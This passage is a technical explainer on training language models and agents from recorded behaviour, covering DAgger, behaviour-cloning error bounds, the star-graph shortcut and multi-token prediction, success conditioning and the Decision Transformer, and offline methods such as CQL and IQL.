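Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the middle term is 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

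This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The first bound uses the error rate on the expert's states, while the second uses the error rate on states that the learners reached, where the right action may be harder to predict. The benefit also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. An agent that enters the wrong month can fix it in a few clicks, but if it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the attempt fails even if an expert takes over. In such tasks $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and DAgger then loses its advantage over plain imitation.

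Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The learner imitated a human driver in *Super Tux Kart* and a near-optimal planning program in *Super Mario Bros.* DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games. Language models can also benefit from training on states they reach themselves.

In both DAgger and counterfactual teaching, an expert labels states that the learner has reached. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but counterfactual teaching addresses hidden information, which misleads even a perfect predictor.

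### How logarithmic loss narrows the gap

An expert who can label thousands of new states is expensive, and most developers still imitate recordings, often with good results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a reason this can work. They show that the square of the horizon appears in earlier error bounds partly because of the choice of loss and the method of analysis. With logarithmic loss, which language models already use, the extra error from learning only from recordings can be much smaller.

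The classical argument counts mistakes one step at a time, whereas Foster and colleagues compare whole attempts. The logarithmic loss, summed over an attempt, is the negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits the policy's distribution of whole attempts to the expert's.

Now suppose the expert is deterministic, so they always do the same thing in the same state. Until the imitator first departs from what the expert would do, both see the same states. The imitator is therefore as likely to depart during its own attempt as it is to disagree with the expert somewhere in one of the expert's attempts, so an imitator that fits the expert's attempts accurately also matches the expert accurately when it acts. An attempt loses no reward if it contains no departure, and at most $R$, the largest total reward available, if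 it does.

If there are $n$ recorded attempts and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, so the left side is how far the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's. The horizon doesn't appear on the right, so when the only reward is 1 for a correct booking, a 100-step task needs no more recordings than a 10-step task, as long as $\Pi$ is no larger.

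If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. If 1% of attempts contain a departure from the expert, the expected loss over 100 steps is at most 1. Departures were much more common in the classical example, because an independent 1% risk at every step produces a departure in 63% of 100-step attempts.

The result also depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The table below shows how the shortfall grows with the horizon for a deterministic expert.

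| | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed maximum | Does not grow | In proportion to $T$ |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

Foster and colleagues prove that when a model shares its parameters across steps, as language models do, no method can improve on the result in general, even if it can question the expert during training. DAgger can still help when each step has its own parameters, and in some special cases. For example, an expert's first action may be very hard to predict while the correction for a wrong one is simple, so a learner does better by learning the correction.

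All this assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the expert's network architecture. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon. It did grow in a task where a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer series.

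Experts who vary their actions in the same situation are harder to imitate. The imitator's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. When every step earns reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon. Questioning the expert during training does not, in general, remove this difficulty.

The assumption that the model can represent the expert is doubtful for a language model, whose "expert" is everyone who wrote its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this assumption fails, next-token prediction can miss the best policy available. If that policy differs from the expert by a small amount $\varepsilon^2$, measured over whole sequences of $T$ tokens, the learned policy can differ by an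 amount on the order of $\varepsilon^2T$. This happens because the loss can be lower for a policy that is slightly better token by token but drifts further from the expert over a whole sequence.

In the worst cases, ordinary logarithmic loss does even worse than this. Rohatgi and colleagues found a modification that limits the growth to roughly $T$, but they prove that no objective that adds up losses token by token can do better. This includes the objectives that methods such as DAgger use. The training data contain enough information to avoid the growth altogether. However, for a simple class of language models, the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can fully avoid it if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

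Continuous actions cause a more severe problem. An imitator can match an expert's click exactly, but a robot's steering angle will always be slightly off, so nearly every attempt departs from the expert at the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away by themselves, if both the expert and the imitator respond smoothly and without randomness.

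The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and a learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. The corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert well. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data has the same weakness, because the recordings lack the information needed to distinguish the systems.

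Some common practices in robotics avoid the exponential result, including action chunking (carrying out several predicted actions before observing again), policies with more complex randomness, and expert recordings that cover a wider range of states. The result is a concern for robots more than for language models, because text is made of discrete tokens.

### A shortcut learned from correct answers

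The usual argument about accumulating errors is based on the assumption that training produces an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found an easy task where training fails to produce one. The cause is teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token of an answer given all the correct tokens before it.

The task uses a map shaped like a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections between points in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the points along that arm. For example, if the connections are 8→2, 5→7, 5→8 and 7→4, with 5 as the centre and 4 as the goal, the answer is 5, 7, 4. Only the first move requires a decision, and it is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because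 the only connection into 4 comes from 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a newer kind of network called Mamba on up to 200,000 such maps. The models fitted their training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they were right about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five, no better than picking an arm at random. GPT-2 Large, which had already learned to predict ordinary text, failed in the same way.

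During training, the model is given the correct 7 before it has to predict 4, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts with 7. The same shortcut works for every later point on a longer arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first move. To get that move right, it must combine several backward look-ups, and it gets no credit if even one of them is wrong.

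When the researchers supplied a random first move, the models followed that arm to its end nearly every time, regardless of where the goal was. This confirmed that the models used the shortcut.

The failure in the star task differs from the accumulation of small errors. If a model usually predicts the right next token but sometimes makes a mistake, a program that checks the model's work and backtracks can recover a good plan. In the star task, there is no plan for the program to recover, because the model guesses the decisive move.

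Two changes to training showed that the networks could do better. When the answer ran from the goal back to the centre, even models trained from scratch could solve the task. The second change, "teacherless" training, replaced the earlier correct steps in the input with blank tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the map alone. In most cases this was too hard for the models even to fit their training data, but with some of the easier maps they learned to solve examples they hadn't seen. They got the later points right first, which suggests that they had learned to work backwards from the goal.

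Predicting several tokens at once is a more practical version of the same remedy. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added extra outputs to a transformer, so that from each position it predicts the next $k$ tokens:

$$\ell_t=-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\log p_1(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})+\cdots+\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})\Big]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at position $t$, $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to that position, and $p_m$ is the probability given by the output that predicts the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the model writes one token at a time as usual, without using the extra outputs.

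On stars with two arms of five points, models given ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of how much data they had. Training them to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples. To find out why, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller star. To produce the extra output, the model has to predict the goal before the middle point is visible, which trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the point that leads to the goal. With ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers are coupled, and neither layer learns its part of the task.

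Predicting several tokens can help even when there is no shortcut to block. The researchers tested this on a branching tree in which every move requires a decision. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. In finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

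Additional token-level objectives can also make a model worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports this for three methods on simple children's stories.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the failure extends to harder tasks, such as writing a story whose opening depends on its ending, but they did not test this. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that their conclusion is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Small transformers could learn the star task with next-token prediction once Frydenlund hid some of the correct answer tokens or replaced them with random ones. Training the model to rank the tokens still to come also worked. These methods worked less well on larger maps, but success on smaller ones is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction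 cannot learn the task at all.

Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it contains only one decision and no simpler versions of that decision to learn from, whereas the altered training lets the model learn parts of the problem separately. This fits the branching-tree result, where ordinary training worked better once each answer contained several decisions. The star task therefore shows that next-token prediction can fail to teach planning, but it is weak evidence that it usually fails.

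### Which failures have appeared in language models?

The best-supported explanation is that errors lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

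A constant error rate would eventually produce failures like this, but the models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers changed the share of wrong answers in the history that the models saw, while keeping its length the same. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the history was correct, but got worse when it contained errors. The researchers saw the same effect in more realistic agent tasks, including online shopping.

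Two of the explanations above fit these results. A history full of wrong totals may be unfamiliar to the model. It may also be evidence about the writer, since in ordinary text someone who has made ten mistakes is likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues favour something close to the second, and describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The models had also all received training beyond prediction.

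Not all models show this effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest that this training may make models tend less to continue the text consistently and more to answer correctly. Another possible reason is that these models worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning, since removing old turns from the history also helped ordinary models.

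Single-step accuracy also matters a great deal. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the same 2025 tests, GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while the large models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six.

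The evidence that language models mistake their own actions for evidence about hidden facts is weaker. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell was the author. Models repeat and defend invented facts, and this mechanism would explain that, but so would a general tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. The direct measurement comes from the padlock game, and Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

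Researchers have seen the path-finding failure in networks they trained specifically on the task, including GPT-2 Large, which is old and small by current standards. Developers of some leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, have since adopted multi-token prediction. Models that reason in writing can also avoid the problem by tracing the path back from the goal before choosing a first move.

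## Can a model optimise by imitating its successes?

Discarding failed attempts and imitating the rest is still supervised learning, with no value function to estimate, but it also solves a precise optimisation problem. If the imitation is exact, it can't lower the success rate, though one round may change very little. This guarantee applies only to whatever the developer counted as success.

### One idea under several names

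In rejection sampling, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier or another model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applies this to reasoning. The model writes out its steps on questions with known answers, and developers fine-tune it on the steps that led to a correct answer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) places these methods in a larger family whose common principle is to "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed."

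Other members of the family keep the failures and label every attempt with its result. Upside-Down RL introduced this approach in 2019, and the Decision Transformer made it popular in 2021. The Decision Transformer treats an attempt as a sequence that repeats three items: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

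The network learns to predict each action from everything before it, including this number. To use the trained model, an operator enters a desired return in place of a recorded one (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The model predicts an action, the environment gives a reward, the operator subtracts that reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target. A prompt presented as coming from an expert programmer works in a similar way, except that nobody has measured how well the code in the training data ran.

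The Decision Transformer did well in early tests. Rawat reports that it scored 267.5 on the Atari game Breakout, compared with 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the leading offline method at the time. A professional player's score is 100 on this scale. A much simpler network that also received target returns later matched the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated movement tasks tested. The benefit therefore seems to come more from conditioning on returns than from the transformer.

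### What one round changes

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that made the attempts. Let $V(s)$ be its chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its chance of success after taking action $a$ there. The success-conditioned policy $\pi_+$ takes each action as often as the successful attempts did. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{success})=\frac{P(a\mid s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

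The new probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. For filtering in the flight example, this is $0.3\times 0.9/0.69$, the same 39% that we got by counting successful sessions.

In this formula, $Q$ is at most 1, so one round can make an action at most $1/V$ times as likely. If half of all attempts succeed, the probability of a rare but excellent action can at most double. If only 1% succeed, it can grow a hundredfold. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so if nobody in the record opened the fare calendar, a model that learns this way will never open it.

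Russo shows how small the change can be with a slot machine that has two arms. Arm 1 pays out 49.5% of the time and arm 2 pays out 50.5%. The starting policy pulls each half the time, so it succeeds half the time. After one exact round, it pulls arm 2 with probability $0.5\times 0.505/0.5=0.505$, and its success rate is

$$0.495\times 0.495+0.505\times 0.505=0.50005$$

Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505. The round gained only 0.00005 out of a possible 0.005, or 1%, although anyone with enough data could see that arm 2 is better.

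Repetition helps because each exact round multiplies the odds of arm 2 against arm 1 by $0.505/0.495$, or about 1.02. To go from 50% to 99%, the odds must rise from 1 to 99, which takes $\ln 99/\ln(0.505/0.495)\approx 230$ rounds. In the flight example, each round multiplies the odds of filtering by 1.5, so 14 rounds are enough to pass 99%.

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning always leads to the best policy. Brun and Sun have since proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) that, under broad conditions, it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, although the multiplier is large when two actions are almost equally good. For tasks of many steps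 with discounted rewards, their upper bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the task.

These results assume exact rounds, but real rounds use a limited number of attempts. With 100 pulls of the two arms, about 50 pay out. The share of payouts from arm 2 typically varies by about 7 percentage points by chance, while the true signal is half a point. An unlucky run of rounds could favour the worse arm until the better one disappears from the data, and the method doesn't force the model to try it again.

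The arms improve so slowly because luck largely decides the outcome. A maths problem with a checkable answer is different, because the same text always gets the same mark. A model that exactly imitated its own correct answers to a problem would write only correct answers to it, so one round of exact imitation would raise its success rate from, say, 5% to 100%.

Fine-tuning only approximates this. If the model's loss on successful answers, summed over all tokens, exceeds the best possible loss by $\Delta$, the success rate falls by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, according to Russo's bound for this kind of setting. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the model was trained on. The filter also keeps correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning, which may fail on the next problem.

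### Why an exact round does no harm

For a single decision, we can work out the new success rate by averaging $Q$ over the new policy:

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,Q(a)=\frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^2}{V}=V+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(Q)$ is the variance of the success rate across the old policy's actions. A variance can't be negative, so the new rate is at least $V$, and it exceeds $V$ whenever some of these actions succeed more often than others.

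Russo extends this to tasks of many steps. The key quantity is action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success:

$$\mathcal I(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[Q(s,a)\big]}{V(s)^2}$$

It is 0.0001 for the two arms and about 0.04 for the flight page. At every state, the proportional improvement is at least this large:

$$\frac{V_{\pi_+}(s)-V_{\pi_0}(s)}{V_{\pi_0}(s)}\;\ge\;\mathcal I(s)\;\ge\;0$$

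For a single decision the two are equal, which accounts for the flight assistant's rise from 69% to about 72%.

Russo's main theorem identifies the optimisation problem that this procedure solves. It is a trust-region problem, which means finding the most promising policy among those close to the current one. Closeness matters because the data describe the states that the old policy visits, and a very different policy might end up elsewhere. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage, $d(s)$ the average number of visits to state $s$ in an attempt, and $d^+(s)$ the same average among successful attempts only. The success-conditioned policy is an exact solution of

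$$\max_\pi\; \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\;\le\;\sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal I(s)$$

The first line estimates the improvement on the assumption that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The second limits how far the policy can move. It measures the change by the chi-squared divergence,

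$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Because of the division by $\pi_0(a)$, making a rare action common counts as a large change, while dropping a rare action altogether counts as a small one. TRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, also limit each change to the policy, but their developers choose the limit. In success conditioning, the data determine the limit, and the policy hardly changes when the choice of action hardly affects success.

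At every state, the chi-squared change from an exact round of imitation equals the action-influence. Developers can therefore estimate what a round achieved by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities along the successful attempts, without running or scoring new attempts. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training, where the imitation is never exact.

### When a high return was luck

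In many tasks, returns can take a range of values, and developers often condition on a high one. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this can go wrong in a gambling environment with three actions. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The policy that collected the data chose each action a third of the time.

Suppose an operator asks for a return of 1. Of the recorded attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble that happened to pay. That gamble's average payoff is −2.5. A model that imitates these attempts perfectly therefore earns, on average,

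$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

It could have earned 1 every time. More data would not help, because the model already matches the selected attempts exactly. The gamble succeeded in all of those attempts by luck, so a model that copies the choice to gamble will not always get the same result. This is related to the prize-or-frog problem.

This result is consistent with Russo's theorem, which is about a yes-or-no event, here "the return was 1". The theorem requires the probability of that event to rise, and it did. The numbers imply that the gamble pays 1 half the time, so the original policy earned exactly 1 in half of its attempts. The new policy does so in five sixths of its attempts, because it takes the safe action two thirds of the time and wins half of its gambles.

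The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average return won't fall, because it counts a huge loss and a small one equally as failures. In this example the average rose from below −0.5 to −0.17, still far below the achievable 1. With a higher target, the average can fall. If one of the gambles occasionally returned 5, a model asked for 5 would choose that gamble every time, and repeating the procedure would never correct this.

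A return threshold is therefore a proxy for the average return. Russo uses a slot machine with 100 arms to show that such a proxy can either speed up learning or misdirect it. One arm pays 0.9 on average and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs are often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. These success rates differ more than the average payoffs do, so the policy improves faster. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 6%, so training moves the policy towards the worse arms.

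Developers can keep the guarantee by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each attempt a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. An attempt with a rescaled return of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being labelled a success. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so exact success conditioning can't lower that average. But progress is slow whenever the actions' average returns are close, as in the two-arm example.

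Paster and colleagues propose another method, ESPER, which groups attempts by behaviour and labels each attempt with its group's average return. Training removes information about chance events from the groups. In the gambling environment, all the attempts that took the gamble with an average return of −2.5 would receive the label −2.5, even those that won. Requesting a return of 1 then selects only the safe action. ESPER achieved the full return of 1.0 on this task, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target return.

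They also tested a short version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the only reward is 1 for making a 128 tile. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference. Success was already a yes-or-no event here, so the proxy can't explain the gap. But the data mixed a trained expert's games with random play, and Russo's result guarantees only that an exact imitator of the wins will do at least as well as that mixture, not that it will match the expert.

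Rawat's simulation of a shop that sells perishable stock to a random number of customers gave similar results. When the record came from a sensible pricing policy, conditioning on a high return didn't help, as the Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible income and plain imitation earned 96.8%. When most recorded prices were random, conditioning did harm, and the Decision Transformer earned 86% while imitation still earned at least 95%.

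### Why good parts of different attempts stay apart

Return conditioning can also fail when nothing depends on chance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Free from Bellman Completeness* with a two-step task. At each step the agent chooses A, which earns nothing, or B, which earns 1. The record contains two attempts, A then B and B then A, each earning 1. Choosing B twice would earn 2. The record includes B at each step, but never both in the same attempt.

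If an operator asks for 2, no recorded attempt has that label, so the result depends on how the model generalises. Zhou and colleagues assume that it falls back on a mixture of the recorded attempts that match its current state. Both attempts were labelled 1 at the start, but one began with A and the other with B, so the model sometimes chooses A first and can't average 2. Asking for 1 doesn't help either. If the model starts with B, it earns 1 and its target drops to 0. It then chooses A, because A is the recorded choice for a target of 0.

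Combining good parts of different attempts is called stitching. A value function makes stitching possible by scoring each action separately, whereas return conditioning labels each action with the total reward from the rest of the attempt it came from.

The assumption about unseen targets may not hold, because a network might happen to extrapolate well. Zhou and colleagues have a second proof that doesn't need it, but it covers only models whose input is the current state and target, without earlier steps. The proof compares two tasks in which the model receives the same state at every step. In one task, B earns a reward of 1 at both steps. In the other, A earns a reward of 1 at the first step and B earns a reward of 1 at the second. With suitable recorded attempts, both tasks produce the same training examples: B with a target of 1 twice, A with a target of 1 once, and A with a target of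 0 once.

The model therefore learns the same policy for both tasks. If it chooses B first with probability $p$, its first action earns $p$ on average in one task and $1-p$ in the other. One of these is at most 0.5, while the best policy would earn 1, so the model falls at least 0.5 short in one of the tasks.

The same weakness appeared in a maze where a ball had to reach a goal. Half of the recorded attempts reached it by a detour, and the other half followed the start of a shorter route and stopped. The best recorded attempt scored 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and imitating only the top 10% of attempts gave 54.0. CQL, which learns values, can in principle stitch attempts together, but it averaged only 34.8.

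Zhou and colleagues' own method scored 91.5. It learned to simulate the maze, generated new attempts in the simulation, and kept those that beat the best recorded attempt. Return conditioning worked once the data contained the combined route.

Filtering by success has the same problem. Suppose the flight assistant finds the right flight in one session but mistypes the passenger's name, and in another it chooses the wrong flight but fills in the form correctly. Both bookings fail, so the filter discards both sessions, including the part of each that the assistant did correctly. If the assistant keeps practising, it may eventually do both parts correctly in one session, which the filter will keep.

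### When repetition becomes online reinforcement learning

Filtering a fixed record once uses no new experience. The procedure becomes a form of online reinforcement learning when developers collect new attempts from the updated model, filter them, and train the model on those that pass. Repeated rejection sampling and repeated rounds of STaR are both examples, even if each round uses a large batch and an ordinary imitation loss.

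The connection is exact when developers replace the data after every update. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average imitation loss on successful attempts by the current model, whose parameters are $\theta_0$, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the success rate. Russo shows that

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}=\frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

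The left side is the direction that best improves how well the model imitates successes, and the right side is the direction that raises the success rate fastest, multiplied by a positive number. They match because discarding failures has the same effect as weighting each attempt by its reward of 0 or 1. Taking one small training step on each fresh batch is therefore, on average, a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

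If developers take many steps on the same batch, only the first is a REINFORCE step, because the batch no longer represents the model's behaviour once the model has changed. The later steps still move the model towards imitating the successes of the earlier version that made the attempts. This target is safe because a model that matched it would succeed at least as often as that earlier version. Developers can therefore reuse each batch, which matters when generating and scoring attempts takes far more resources than training on them.

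## What can reinforcement learning extract from a fixed record of behaviour?

Unlike imitation, offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of each action, so it can combine good steps from attempts that went wrong elsewhere. Its main weakness is that it selects actions with high estimates, and the highest estimates are often for actions that nobody in the record tried.

### Combining parts of different attempts

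Levine explains the idea with records of technical support conversations. A friendly worker lifts an angry customer's mood by asking about their day, but then gives the wrong answer. Another is less charming but can solve difficult problems. Even if we imitated each worker in the conversations that suited them best, we would have no example of anyone calming an angry customer and then fixing a difficult problem.

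If other conversations show that customers in a good mood stay patient through a long repair, an algorithm with a value function can learn that the friendly opening was useful, even though that conversation failed.

Here is an invented version with numbers. Solving the problem earns 10, a friendly chat costs 1 in time, and an argument costs 6. The record contains two attempts, both with an angry customer:

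- The friendly worker chats (−1), the customer calms down, and the worker guesses at an answer, which fails (0). The total is −1.
- The skilled worker argues (−6), the customer eventually calms down, and the worker finds the fault step by step (+10). The total is 4.

Let $Q(s,a)$ now stand for the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The Bellman update revises this estimate using one recorded step, which had reward $r$ and led to state $s'$:

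$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can be 1 here, and the second term is 0 if the attempt has ended. With a calm customer, guessing is worth 0 and step-by-step repair is worth 10. With an angry customer, chatting is worth $-1+10=9$ and arguing is worth $-6+10=4$. The best policy is therefore to chat and then repair, for a total of 9, although the best recorded attempt totalled only 4. A neural network learns these values by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the update.

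Taking the maximum matters when most of the record is poor. Suppose nine in ten workers guessed when the customer was calm, and workers could also offer an immediate refund worth 2. If the update used the average recorded action, a calm customer would be worth 1 and chatting would be worth 0, so the model would offer refunds. With the maximum, chatting is still worth 9, so the model would chat.

The two attempts can be combined only because both reach the same state, a calm customer. Two real conversations almost never contain identical text, so the network has to recognise when two customers are in a similar mood. Levine expects pretraining to help, because a customer's mood helps predict what they will type.

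### Why untried actions look too good

The maximum in the Bellman update covers every possible action, including those missing from the record. Suppose nobody ever gave ten of the possible replies to a calm customer. Each is worth 5, but the network's estimate is equally likely to be 8 too high or 8 too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of these replies has an estimate of 13 is $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%.

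The update then values a calm customer at 13 and chatting at 12, so the model will chat and then give the overrated reply. Together these actually earn $-1+5=4$. The model has given up a plan worth 9 because of errors that average zero.

An online learner would try the reply, receive a reward of 5 and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, and further updates carry the error back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 added at every update can grow into an overestimate of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. More recordings of the same behaviour won't help if they still don't include the overrated reply.

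*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured such errors on recordings of a simulated hopping robot. A standard safeguard is to train several networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, this still overestimated the policy's value by 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty. On the same dataset, an algorithm designed for online learning scored 0.8 and plain imitation scored 29, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

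### Penalising untried actions

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the recorded behaviour, the target is the right side of the Bellman update, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithmic term is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down the highest estimates. The next term pushes up the estimates of recorded actions.

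Suppose a state has one recorded reply with an estimate of 10 and one untried reply with an estimate of 13. The untried reply has a weight of $e^{13}/(e^{13}+e^{10})\approx0.95$ in the smooth maximum, so the penalty pushes its estimate down with strength $0.95\alpha$ and pushes the recorded reply's estimate up equally hard. But the squared error keeps the recorded reply's estimate near its target, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. The untried reply's estimate has no such constraint, so it falls.

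Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value. Their proof covers simple models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. On the dataset where the error was 26 trillion, CQL's estimate was too low by 7.48, and its policy scored 58.

The penalty also discourages good actions that are rare in the record. CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the data, minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence from the recorded behaviour, the same measure of change that appears in Russo's analysis of success conditioning. For the single decision on the flight results page, a model trained with $\alpha=1$ would filter only 33% of the time, compared with 30% in the record, and succeed 70% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$ it would filter 62% of the time and succeed 78% of the time, and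 with $\alpha$ below 0.045 it would always filter. Without running new attempts, a developer can't directly check which $\alpha$ is best.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an untried action while it learns. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced the method, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks it into three steps:

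1. Learn a value $V(s)$ close to that of the best recorded actions in each state.
2. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$.
3. Imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a high advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

The first step uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives different weights to errors above and below it. $V$ minimises

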